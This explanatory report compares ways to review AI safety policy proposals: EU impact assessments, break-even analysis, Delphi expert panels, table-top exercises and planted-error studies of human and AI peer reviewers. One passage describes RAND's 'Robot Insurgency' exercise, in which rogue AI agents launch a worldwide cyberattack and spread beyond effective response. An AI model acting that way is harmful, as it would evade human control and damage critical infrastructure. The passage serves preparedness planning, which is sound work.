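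Most of the disagreement about small companies concerns the cost of quality management systems. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that counting this cost would be "misleading", because most companies that make AI systems already have such a system. *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) points out that the Commission left out some types of cost found in its own supporting study, and that the Center for Data Innovation seems to have missed this. The Commission's assumption is reasonable for a maker of medical devices, but less so for a start-up that writes recruitment software. Counting how many companies of each kind the law would cover would have helped more than further estimates of the total cost.

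Voss also questioned the hourly wage of €32 used in the estimates. Companies at workshops in 2020 had called that wage too low. Doubling it would add about €6,000–7,000 to the stadium company's cost of meeting the requirements. If the company had to set up a quality management system, its first-year costs would rise by at least €187,000. Reviewers with little time should first check the assumption that changes the total most.

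### Three opinions on the Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission gave no figures for the AI Act's benefits, but it gave very large figures for the benefits of its next major AI law. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) says the law is meant to strengthen Europe's cloud and AI industry. One measure concerns "sovereign" cloud services, which would make Europe less dependent on foreign providers. The law is industrial policy rather than AI safety, but the record of its review is unusually complete.

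The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026) gave a negative opinion on the first draft after a meeting in January. Among other things, it criticized the ratios of benefits to costs as "not plausible". For example, the department had assumed that small European cloud providers would become much more energy-efficient, and that EU-funded research would achieve better results than the largest global cloud companies. The Board asked how this would happen. It also wanted an economic model that others could verify, and a test of how much the results depended on the most important assumptions.

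The department submitted a second draft in February and received another negative opinion. It admitted that it had chosen some assumptions arbitrarily, but the Board found that these still appeared to "drive the results of the analysis". The Board gave as examples the market share European companies would gain and the extra price of sovereign services. The Board also thought that the department had overestimated the benefits and left out some of the costs of switching to new services.

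The Regulatory Scrutiny Board noted that its opinion was normally final and that the department could seek political guidance on whether to proceed. The department submitted a third draft on 30 April. The Board issued a positive opinion dated 8 May, and the Commission proposed the law on 3 June.

The third opinion contains little of the earlier criticism of the department's assumptions. The department had made assumptions about how many uses would need each of four levels of sovereignty, and the Board questioned whether these were representative. It also asked why the department had set a threshold for dependence on foreign suppliers at 50%, and why the cost summary left out the cost of moving data and software. But it did not mention market shares or the extra price of sovereign services.

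The department may have replaced those assumptions with evidence, or the Board may have decided not to raise the issue again. Readers cannot tell which from the opinions, and eight days was little time to recheck an economic model.

### Rare disasters and break-even analysis

This kind of review suits the options in an AI safety proposal well. The Board made the Commission define what it wanted to regulate and say why, and a licensing plan needs the same definition and justification. But the Board examines only what the Commission proposes, so it did not review the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which legislators added during later negotiations. The Commission complains in its 2026 reform plan that national governments have never assessed the effects of their own amendments, and that Parliament no longer does so.

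Benefits are harder to review. The main benefit of a safety measure may be preventing a disaster, and there is little data on how often such disasters would happen without the measure. If an assessment lists costs in euros but marks benefits as "not quantifiable", one politician may treat the benefits as zero and another as unlimited. But making up a probability would repeat the mistake in the cloud assessment.

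Break-even analysis offers a way around this. Instead of estimating how much a measure would reduce the risk, the authors calculate how much it would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost:

required reduction in the yearly chance of disaster = yearly cost of the measure ÷ cost of the disaster

Suppose a licence costs €500 million a year and guards against a disaster that would cost €100 billion. The licence breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.5 percentage points.

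| Cost of the disaster | Reduction needed if the licence costs €100 million a year | Reduction needed if it costs €500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | 1 percentage point | 5 percentage points |
| €100 billion | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| €1 trillion | 0.01 points | 0.05 points |

If the yearly chance of a €100 billion disaster is 1% without the licence, a licence costing €500 million a year would have to halve that chance to break even. If the chance is only 0.1%, even a licence that eliminated the risk would cost too much.

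Break-even analysis can help because experts can often judge whether a number exceeds a threshold when they cannot give the exact number. A biosecurity researcher may refuse to estimate how much a licence would reduce the risk, but still be confident that the reduction is more than one in 2,000. The calculation also shows when a dispute about costs matters. If the licence cost €11.3 billion a year, the highest estimate for the AI Act in 2025, it would have to lower the chance of a €100 billion disaster by 11 percentage points, which is impossible if that chance is only 1%. For a €10 trillion disaster, the required reduction would be 0.11 points, so even the highest cost estimate might not rule the licence out.

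The objection to comparing a measure's cost with the harm it might prevent is that a large enough disaster can justify almost any measure. If analysts put a vast price on human extinction, a tiny reduction in its probability will cover the cost of nearly any measure, and no expert can show that the measure won't achieve that reduction. Opponents can make the same argument for the opposite policy, such as building advanced AI faster so that an authoritarian state doesn't build it first. Part of the problem is that people have no experience that would help them tell a reduction of 0.05 points from one of 0.005. Estimating the cost of a disaster also requires putting a price on human lives, which is a value judgement.

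A measure that passes the break-even test isn't necessarily the best option. If a licence for developers breaks even, a duty to report training runs might also break even and reduce the risk more for each euro. The risk reduction must also be net of any risk the measure adds. For example, a licence could drive developers to countries with weaker rules and raise the risk it was supposed to lower.

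Break-even analysis works best for disasters of limited size, and when the reviewers' estimates are all clearly above or below the required figure. If they expect the €500 million licence to lower the yearly chance of a €100 billion disaster by between 0.6 and 2 percentage points, the licence passes. If their estimates run from 0.01 to 2 points, the organiser should report that the test was inconclusive.

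## Asking a panel to rate proposals and trying them out in exercises

A break-even test needs an estimate of how much a measure would reduce a risk, and for most AI proposals that estimate has to come from experts' judgement. Experts who meet in person often defer to the most senior person there, and few like to change their minds in front of colleagues. A Delphi study is meant to avoid these problems by having experts answer a survey anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. Some proposals also depend on what officials would do under pressure, which a survey can't easily show. For those, an organiser can hold a table-top exercise, where participants play the decision-makers in an invented crisis.

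### Running a Delphi study

A Delphi study of a policy proposal can follow six steps:

1. The organiser turns the proposal's claims into survey items and tries out the wording on a few people.
2. The organiser chooses the rating scales and writes down what will count as consensus.
3. The experts rate each item and explain their ratings, without knowing who else is on the panel.
4. The organiser sends everyone the spread of ratings and the reasons, without names.
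5. The experts rate the same items again and may change their answers.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, often two or three, the organiser publishes the ratings and the reasons.

If an item says "AI developers should need a licence", each expert will imagine a different licence. A better item would be "If Congress enacts this licence in 2027, developers without one will still need at least 18 months to match the reference model in 2029." Some organisers interview experts first to find out what to ask. For one Delphi study, the American Foundation for the Blind turned the themes of its interviews into survey questions, reworded to keep the participants anonymous so that nobody's reputation would influence the ratings.

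Trying out the wording can reveal items that experts will struggle to answer. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, including the risk to the welfare of AI systems themselves. None of the ten kinds of harm on their severity scale was harm to an AI system, so they told the experts to adapt the human rights column. The experts found this difficult, and several noted that their ratings expressed uncertainty about the question rather than a view of the risk.

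Each scale should measure one thing. For the compute-threshold licence, the panel could use four:

| Scale | What the experts would rate |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | If the licence is in force, how likely is it to keep unlicensed developers 18 months from the reference model until 2029? |
| Technical feasibility | How likely are inspectors to detect a training run above the threshold? |
| Likelihood of adoption | How likely is Congress to enact the licence within five years? |
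| Desirability | Given its benefits and costs, should Congress enact it? |

Averaging these scales would discard much of the information in the panel's ratings. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 9, experts give the licence 8 for effectiveness and 2 for likelihood of adoption, and give a voluntary safety standard 3 and 7. Both proposals average 5, which hides the fact that the licence needs more political support and the voluntary standard needs stronger content. Desirability should also stay separate because it depends partly on value judgements.

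The survey needs a "don't know" option for every item. Without one, a lawyer who doesn't know whether inspectors could find a training run will probably choose the middle score, and the organiser will mistake ignorance for a moderate opinion. For factual items, it also helps to publish the relevant specialists' ratings separately from everyone else's.

Saeri and colleagues give two reasons for showing experts each other's answers. Experts can learn from each other's reasoning without knowing whose it is, which reduces the influence of status. They can also correct misunderstandings, such as two people reading a definition differently, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to be real. But an expert who rated the licence 8 and sees that everyone else chose 3 may move to 5 just to fit in. The organiser can partly guard against this by asking anyone who changes a rating to name the argument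 that persuaded them.

### Deciding what counts as consensus

The organiser has to set the rule for consensus before seeing any ratings, or they will be tempted to pick one that the results satisfy. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used thresholds from earlier published work in a Delphi study of 29 European AI experts. The experts gave ratings on a five-point scale, and the study identified the two neighbouring scores that together were chosen most often. Consensus was high if more than 80% of the experts had chosen either of those scores, medium if more than 70% had, and low if more than 60% had.

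A rule for defining consensus can mislead even when it is fixed in advance. One item was a prediction that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on increasingly large and capable models in the next few years. Of the experts who answered, 41% called this unlikely and another 41% chose the neutral score. Under the rule, this counts as a high consensus of 82%, although half of those experts were neutral. A better rule would count only people on the same side of the midpoint. Only 46% thought severe restrictions unlikely or very unlikely, which is not a consensus.

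In a small panel, one person's answer can change an item's label. Ojanen and colleagues also asked whether the EU should regulate the chips and computing power behind AI, as well as the ways people use it. This is the item closest to a compute threshold. Eleven of nineteen experts (58%) agreed, which put the item in the "none" category for consensus. If one more person had agreed, the share would have been 63% and the label "low consensus". Organisers of small panels should therefore publish the number of people behind each percentage.

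### Two panels on AI safety measures

In 2024, researchers surveyed 76 specialists on 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The specialists came from fields such as AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. They rated how effective each measure would be and could mark it as technically infeasible. They judged a wide range of the measures both effective and feasible.

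That survey was a useful step because it covered remedies as well as dangers. But a measure that engineers could build may still never become law. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) covered the law as well, and is the closest published example of experts testing the kind of recommendations that AI safety reports make. The three researchers work at RAND, an American research institute that advises governments. In January and February 2025, they held three rounds of questions with 24 US-based experts on AI technology and policy about eleven categories of legal and policy measures.

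The experts doubted that the measures would give AI developers much reason to make a catastrophe less likely, and they were uncertain whether most categories were desirable or feasible. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. They considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures in the next five to ten years.

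Romanosky and colleagues conclude that decision-makers may do best to focus on the promising categories that don't need federal action, where progress may come from individual states, companies and nongovernmental groups. Romanosky and colleagues suggest well-structured disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours to protect researchers who look for dangerous flaws in AI systems. By the time they published, California had already gone further by requiring incident reports in SB 53.

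Supporters of the compute-threshold licence should take this result seriously, because a licence probably falls into one of the categories the panel rated least promising. But the result is weak evidence that this licence would fail. The panel rated broad categories, so an expert who disliked government restrictions in general may never have considered a threshold with an 18-month breakout time. The result also combines doubts about whether a measure would work with doubts about whether anyone would adopt it. Greg Allen's forecast about Gladstone's training limit concerned adoption. Better drafting may not alter such a political forecast, but a new government or a serious accident might.

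The experts answered in the weeks around Donald Trump's return to the presidency, when new federal limits on AI companies looked especially unlikely. The open letter from AI company employees on pacing AI research followed about seventeen months later. A panel might now rate political feasibility differently while holding the same view of whether inspectors could enforce a limit. An organiser that keeps the two scales separate can repeat the political questions without redoing the whole study.

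The experts grew more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories as the rounds went on. Perhaps one of them pointed out obstacles that the others had overlooked, in which case the later ratings are better than the earlier ones. Or the optimists may have noticed that they were outnumbered and changed their ratings to match the majority. The written reasons are the best way to tell which happened. If the experts who lowered their ratings cite a specific obstacle, such as a limit on an agency's powers, a lawyer can check whether it exists.

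### Why Europeans rejected what Americans preferred

The European study seems to contradict RAND's. In mid-2024, Ojanen and colleagues asked whether EU policy should keep relying on industry to regulate itself through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. Four-fifths of respondents disagreed. One wrote that "competition and market dynamics make self-regulation wholly unsuitable", and added that companies in the UK had promised early access for testing and then failed to provide it.

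The two panels differed in membership. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people, of whom 29 responded, mostly academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks and other nongovernmental organisations. Only two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second. They acknowledge that this mix may have produced greater faith in formal regulation. They also cite an earlier Delphi study on the ethics of AI in which formal regulation was among the least supported options, so distrust of voluntary measures is not a settled view among experts.

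The experts were also asked different questions. The Europeans said what the EU ought to do, at a time when it had just agreed on a binding AI law. RAND's experts judged which measures were promising in a country whose national government was unlikely to act. When the Europeans rated what was desirable and what was likely separately, their answers differed widely. For example, 86% wanted robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade, but only just over a quarter thought it likely. Ojanen and colleagues add that the experts thought voluntary measures more likely than enforceable rules, given political realities. So the Europeans and the Americans may largely agree about what governments will do but disagree about how to respond.

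The American study therefore shouldn't be cited as proof that mandatory audits don't work, or the European one as proof that voluntary standards don't. For someone designing a licence, the European results on enforcement are more useful. When Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep the AI Act effective as technology changes, 84% of respondents said sufficient resources for the authorities were important, and 78% said the same of updating the rules through secondary legislation. Respondents considered a technology-neutral definition of AI less important, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, scored lowest. This suggests that a review of the licence should focus more on whether the agency could hire inspectors and revise its threshold quickly, and less on the legal definition of a model.

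The European study was a policy Delphi, a version of the method that aims to map disagreements rather than produce a consensus. Ojanen and colleagues also departed from the usual procedure by asking new questions in the second round, showing the experts only general findings from the first, and including seven newcomers among the nineteen second-round participants. This brought in more points of view, but because nobody rated the same item twice, the study can't show whether the experts would have changed their minds after reading each other's arguments.

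Their first round also shows why it is better to have experts rate options than rank them. Several participants found the ranking questions hard because they considered many of the options equally important. Public participation came last in one ranking, although several experts praised it in their comments. An option ranked last may still be a good one, and rating each option separately would show this.

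### Ranking risks does not test remedies

The study of 272 experts is much larger than any of these, but it contains the least information about which policies to adopt. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked the experts, over three rounds, how likely each of the 24 risks was to cause harm of different severities within five years. They defined catastrophic harm as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The average estimate for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%.

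The experts also considered a future in which organisations and governments adopt "pragmatic mitigations". In that future, only five risks stayed above 10%, although all 24 stayed above 5%. The experts evidently believe the mitigations would help, but they rated them as a package, so their answers don't show how much of the reduction, if any, they would attribute to a licence. To find out, the organiser would have to ask for the chance of catastrophe with and without the licence, keeping everything else the same.

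The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless draws policy conclusions from the ratings, calling for stronger controls, enforceable rules to back up voluntary action by developers, and international coordination. Peter Slattery, who helped to run the study, argues in an article by MIT Sloan that laws and treaties "may become necessary" because competing laboratories and governments have limited incentives to slow down or to invest enough in safety. The argument is Slattery's own, but the experts' answers partly support it. They thought that developers and governments had the most responsibility for addressing the risks, and that users and the public were the most vulnerable. When RAND asked a panel directly about mandatory measures, the panel put them last.

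A risk study can provide one of the numbers in a break-even calculation. A 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities over five years is about 4.7% a year, if the chance is the same each year. The €500 million licence breaks even against a €100 billion disaster if it lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, or about a tenth of that yearly risk. A second panel would need to judge whether it could do so. The 21.5% figure is also uncertain. Saeri and colleagues point out that these averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated to how often such events occur. Small changes to the definitions could also have moved some risks across the 10% line.

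### A median that nobody gave

Suppose twelve experts rate the effectiveness of the licence from 1 to 9, and these are their final scores:

2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9

The median is 5.5, halfway between the sixth and seventh scores, which are 4 and 7. Nobody gave a score of 5 or 6. Publishing only the median would lead Congress to believe that the experts consider the licence moderately effective, when none of them does.

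A second panel could have the same median and mean something entirely different:

| | Split panel | Lukewarm panel |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Median | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Middle half of the scores | 3 to 8 | 5 to 6 |
| Experts within one point of the median | None | All twelve |

The median of the split panel is also unstable, and one expert out of twelve can decide whether the licence looks promising or poor. The median rises from 5.5 to 7 if the expert who chose 4 changes to 7, and falls to 4 if one of the two who chose 7 changes to 4 instead.

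People who drop out can have the same effect. Ten of the 22 experts in the first European round did not return for the second. If four of the harshest critics, who gave scores of 2, 2, 3 and 3, left the split panel, the median of the remaining eight would be 7.5, and three-quarters of them would rate the licence 7 or higher. The panel would seem to have moved towards agreement without anyone changing their mind. Organisers should report the ratings given by those who left.

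Publishing all twelve scores would reveal the split, but only the written reasons can explain it. The right response depends on the explanation:

| Why the experts disagree | What the organiser should do |
|---|---|
| The low raters assume that developers can move abroad, and the high raters assume that allied countries will pass the same law. | Ask for a rating in each case. |
| Everyone who has inspected a data centre gave a low score. | Ask the inspectors for their evidence and show it to the others. |
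| Some experts took "unlicensed developers" to include foreign governments. | Correct the wording and repeat the item. |
| The experts expect the same delay but disagree about whether it is long enough to matter. | Report a value judgement and leave it to Congress. |

If the disagreement comes from assumptions about other countries, the authors can improve the proposal by making the licence take effect only once certain allies have agreed to a similar one. A vote count would not have revealed this option. Verbal summaries can hide disagreement too. A summary that calls a measure's feasibility "uncertain", as RAND's does for most of its categories, could describe 24 experts who are all unsure or two groups of twelve who confidently disagree. Anyone who relies on such a summary should first check how the ratings were spread.

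### How table-top exercises work

Experts filling in a survey may assume that an agency will act on a warning, without asking who would receive it or what that person could legally do next. In an exercise, a participant has to receive the warning and decide what to do. RAND's "Day After" exercises give participants a crisis that is already under way, assign them official roles and ask them to agree on a response.

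Girven, writing for RAND's centre on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes a series of exercises that used this method. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In about a year, the team ran 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders played for more than 1,400 hours in total, which implies about 13 or 14 players a session.

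In one scenario, *Two Moonshots*, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months, while an American company says it already has AGI and asks the US government for immediate support. Across six sessions, players repeatedly lacked a credible way to verify technical claims, an established way to deal with the leading laboratories, and enough time for analysis.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on *Robot Insurgency*, a scenario that RAND ran four times. Participants played the president's most senior national security advisers after rogue AI agents launched a worldwide cyberattack. They favoured very different, incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own. Many also thought that the United States currently lacked the means to respond, and that an effective response to a rogue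 AI might be almost impossible because it had already spread so widely. They wanted the government to improve its ability to analyse AI and cyberattacks quickly, strengthen critical infrastructure, and write a detailed response plan before any such crisis.

This is relevant to recommendations that seem unrelated to cyberattacks. For example, a proposal might require the government to retaliate against any state that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. The exercise suggests that reviewers should ask how officials would identify the attacker and how long that would take.

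### Three European governments and a fictional model

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues held sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which they describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026). RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, and based them on the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. In each country, fifteen to twenty officials played members of the Cabinet.

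The crisis concerned FlowGPT, an invented frontier model whose developer had received public money and political backing. In the first turn, criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. The government could pressure the developer, but only by admitting its own mistake and harming a company it had promoted as a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards. This model was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run it, so the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped much.

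The sessions exposed several gaps in preparation:

| What went wrong in the exercise | What participants wanted in advance |
|---|---|
| They spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. | Agreed triggers for escalation |
| They did not know which infrastructure and government systems were most exposed. | Systematic reviews of cyberdefences |
| They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. | Independent technical experts, and a duty or incentive for developers to share information |
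| International negotiations were too slow. | Agreements that governments can activate quickly |

The officials also found that giving specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk was more useful than issuing a general warning or saying nothing. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement to get more information from developers. This would give a government some influence over a company like the one behind FlowGPT, but probably none over a foreign competitor that publishes its model and wants nothing from that government.

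The second turn is a good test for many AI safety proposals, because a rule that gives the state power over a few known developers may work well until an equally capable model becomes available elsewhere. A similar exercise could test the licence by introducing an open-weight equivalent of the reference model halfway through. If the players then have no use for the licence, its proponents should say how long they expect it to remain useful, or add measures that don't depend on controlling developers, such as better defences for hospitals and power grids.

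An exercise meant to test a recommendation needs a slightly different design from one meant to train officials. The organiser could give several groups the same crisis, with the licence in force for half of them. The crisis might begin when a cloud company reports what appears to be an unlicensed training run. The players at the agency would have two days of game time to decide whether to stop the run, using only the powers in the draft bill. Observers would write down every question the bill leaves open, such as who can order the company to switch off the chips and what happens if a court suspends the order. Each question could then go into the response log. In written reviews, surveys and exercises, reviewers should look for ways to obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose.

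### Why a played decision is weak evidence

Girven writes that the aim of RAND's series is "not prediction but preparedness", and there are good reasons not to treat the exercises as predictions. A minister who shuts down a national AI company might lose an election or a lawsuit, and players don't face those risks. Most players also wouldn't make these decisions in real life. The officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France were senior, but they were playing Cabinet members, who answer to parties and voters. Players can also see who is speaking, unlike the members of a Delphi panel, so one confident person can lead the whole group.

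The person who writes the scenario also decides much of what the players can discover. The officials struggled to confront FlowGPT's developer partly because RAND had written the state in as the developer's sponsor. Players who read that nobody can yet assess a model independently are likely to conclude that the government needs independent assessors. The finding may still be right, since real officials know which experts their ministries employ, but a reviewer should check it outside the game, for example by asking each country's cybersecurity agency whether it has ever assessed how exposed its hospitals are to attacks that use AI.

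There are also too few sessions to show how often officials would make a given choice. If all four groups in a scenario like *Robot Insurgency* decided to shut down part of the internet, the true share of groups that would do so could still be only 47%. At that share, four randomly chosen groups would all make that choice about 5% of the time, because 0.47<sup>4</sup> is about 0.05. In practice, the groups aren't a random sample, since the same organisation chooses the players, writes the scenario and runs every session. The calculation also applies only to choices made in a game.

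Exercises are much better at revealing omissions than at showing that a policy works. If one group finds that the draft bill names nobody who can halt a training run, that gap needs fixing whether or not other groups would have noticed it. Even a hundred smooth sessions would not prove that the licence works, because real developers and foreign governments may do things that no scenario writer thought of.

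Researchers can also combine exercises with other evidence. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, published in June 2026, draws on five table-top exercises, a literature review and interviews with practitioners to propose what businesses and civil society could do about AI risks. Some of its proposals may help fill the gap that RAND's Delphi panel expected the federal government to leave. But they are new recommendations, and someone else should review them too.

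If an organiser has the resources for both methods, it should usually hold the exercise first, because the problems players run into make good survey items. After the European sessions, for instance, a Delphi panel could rate possible triggers for declaring a national crisis, such as cyberattacks closing ten hospitals in a week. The experts could give each trigger separate ratings for how likely it is to come early enough and how likely it is to cause a false alarm.

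## How many errors reviewers find, and what AI reviewers add

Written reviews, expert panels and exercises all depend on people noticing what is wrong with a proposal. The best evidence on how often they do comes from the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, where researchers deliberately put mistakes into papers and counted how many its reviewers caught.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) took three published papers, each about a randomised trial of a way to organise clinical work, removed the authors' names, and added nine major and five minor errors to each. They report that the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 29–33% of the major errors. The reviewers also caught about one of the five minor errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022).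 The standard deviation was nearly two errors, so it was common for a reviewer to find only one major error, or to find four.

Reviewers most often noticed that the researchers had assigned patients to groups in a biased way. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned this, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the context of a study. Reviewers of policy reports may therefore miss important errors, because whether a recommendation works depends heavily on context, such as what an agency already does and which laws already apply.

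The true detection rate could be higher or lower than these averages suggest. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, point out that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn a paper. The reviewers also knew that the papers were part of a study, which may have made them lazier or more careful. Only about half of the reviewers considered for the study took part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed, so the journal's typical reviewer may be worse than the average participant.

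Reviewers of a policy draft could also stop early. A former regulator who concludes that an agency could never hire enough inspectors has little reason to check the breakout time calculation. The charge should therefore ask reviewers to assess every claim assigned to them, even if a problem with the first one looks fatal to the recommendation.

### What training changed

In the *BMJ* study, Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. On the next paper, two to three months later, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors, the self-taught group 3.14 and the untrained group 2.13. About six months after the training, the two trained groups found 3.18 and 3.37 errors and the untrained group 2.71. After adjusting for the reviewers' earlier performance, the researchers could no longer distinguish that difference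 from chance.

Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejecting the second paper, which was the right decision given how bad the papers were. In the self-taught group, 92% recommended rejection, compared with 76% of untrained reviewers. Participants were too optimistic about the effect of training, as 81% of those who evaluated the workshop expected to write better reviews.

Later summaries of the evidence also found little or no benefit from training reviewers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers ten trials, only one of which provided evidence on error detection. In that trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors on average and untrained reviewers found 2.7, but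 Cochrane has little confidence in this small difference.

Sending reviewers on a one-day course would therefore do little to improve a policy review. Earlier research linked long training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviewing, which is a reason to choose people who already have deep knowledge of the claim. Adding a second reviewer may help more than training the first. A short course helps a reviewer find roughly half an error more on average, while a second independent reviewer would raise the expected number of errors found from 2.6 to about 4.5.

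### What more reviewers buy

If each reviewer finds a given error with probability 0.29, each misses it with probability 0.71. The chance that at least one of *n* independent reviewers finds it is

1 − 0.71<sup>*n*</sup>.

Three reviewers would find a given major error 64% of the time, and five would find it 82% of the time. It would take nine reviewers to reach 95%. Five reviewers would have only about a 17% chance of finding all nine major errors in a paper.

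These figures are too optimistic because some errors are much harder to find than others. Suppose a reviewer has a 0.69 chance of finding each of three easy errors and a 0.09 chance of finding each of six hard ones. A single reviewer still finds 29% of the nine errors on average, but adding more reviewers helps less because they mostly find the same easy errors.

| Reviewers | Share found if all errors are equally hard | Share found if three are easy and six are hard | Share of the hard errors found |
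|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 42% | 17% |
| 3 | 64% | 49% | 25% |
| 5 | 82% | 58% | 38% |
| 10 | 97% | 74% | 61% |

The split between easy and hard errors is invented, but the *BMJ* reviewers did find some errors far more often than others. A hard error is more likely to get past every reviewer when they share a background, because an error that is hard for one of them to find is probably hard for all of them. The IPCC's false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers survived two rounds of expert comments in this way.

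In a policy review, also, only some of the reviewers are qualified to check any given claim. Of a dozen people reviewing the compute-threshold licence, perhaps two can judge whether inspectors would detect a hidden training run. For that claim *n* is 2, and the other ten add almost nothing. If the two specialists are no better than the *BMJ*'s reviewers, there is an even chance that both miss a given mistake. If each has a 0.6 chance of finding it, the chance that both miss it is only 16%. An organiser who can pay for one more reviewer should therefore choose someone who can check the claim that matters most and has the fewest qualified reviewers.

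### When experts' forecasts are wrong

Some claims in a recommendation are predictions, and a whole field can be wrong about a prediction in the same direction. Adding reviewers then helps little, because the new reviewers probably share the mistake.

This matters for any recommendation that depends on a date. Suppose a panel expects a dangerous capability in four years, and Congress and the new agency need three years to get a licence working, which seems to leave a year to spare. If the capability takes 30% less time than the panel expects, it will arrive before the licence is working.

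The same kind of error could affect the licence's breakout time. Suppose the experts think that the computation needed to match GPT-4 halves every 12 months, and emergency planners need six months of warning. The 18-month threshold would then seem to give planners enough warning for 19 months. If the true halving time is 8 months, it would do so for less than 13 months, and an agency that plans its first revision for month 18 would leave planners without enough warning for more than five months.

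Believing whoever predicts the fastest progress is a poor safeguard against this. Company leaders have a commercial interest in predicting fast progress, and forecasters can expect it too soon, as Hans Moravec did when he predicted human-level AI by 2010. Someone who predicts capabilities well may also know nothing about how a law would change a company's behaviour.

Reviewers should instead test a recommendation against several dates, including one well before the panel's median. If it works only for the later dates, its authors can replace a fixed timetable with a trigger. For example, the recommendation could require the agency to revise its threshold within 60 days of any developer matching the reference model with half the computation. A trigger imposes little burden if progress is slow, but someone has to be able to tell when its condition has been met.

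### Planted errors and AI reviewers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran a planted-error experiment with AI systems in place of human reviewers. They took 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and had language models insert 357 errors. Each error was a misstatement of a cited paper, a changed number, a broken equation or a more general fault, such as an abstract that contradicted the results. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant.

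Each AI reviewer read four copies of every paper. Three copies usually contained four planted errors each, and the fourth had none, so Zubeldia and colleagues could also count false alarms. A panel of three language models decided whether each review had caught each error.

Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve reviewers. Six were ordinary language models, given either a one-sentence request for a referee report or nearly 6,000 words of instructions. Two were versions of Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can run programs and open files. Another was Skepthical, which they built themselves. It combines models from three companies, recalculates figures with code and has to open the papers an author cites. The last three were review systems that other teams had made public.

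In the table, the first figure in each cell is for astrophysics and the second for machine learning. The false-alarm rate is the share of a reviewer's complaints about the clean copies that the judges considered clearly wrong.

| Reviewer | Citations (%) | Numbers (%) | Mathematics (%) | General (%) | All errors (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 | 2.8 / 4.0 |
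| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 | 3.4 / 13.0 |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 | 3.5 / 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 | 5.2 / 11.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 | 5.6 / 22.7 |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 60 / 64 | 8.7 / 9.2 |
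| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 | 1.0 / 5.9 |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 9 / 16 | 42 / 42 | 19 / 24 | 44 / 56 | 29 / 34 | 7.4 / 7.4 |
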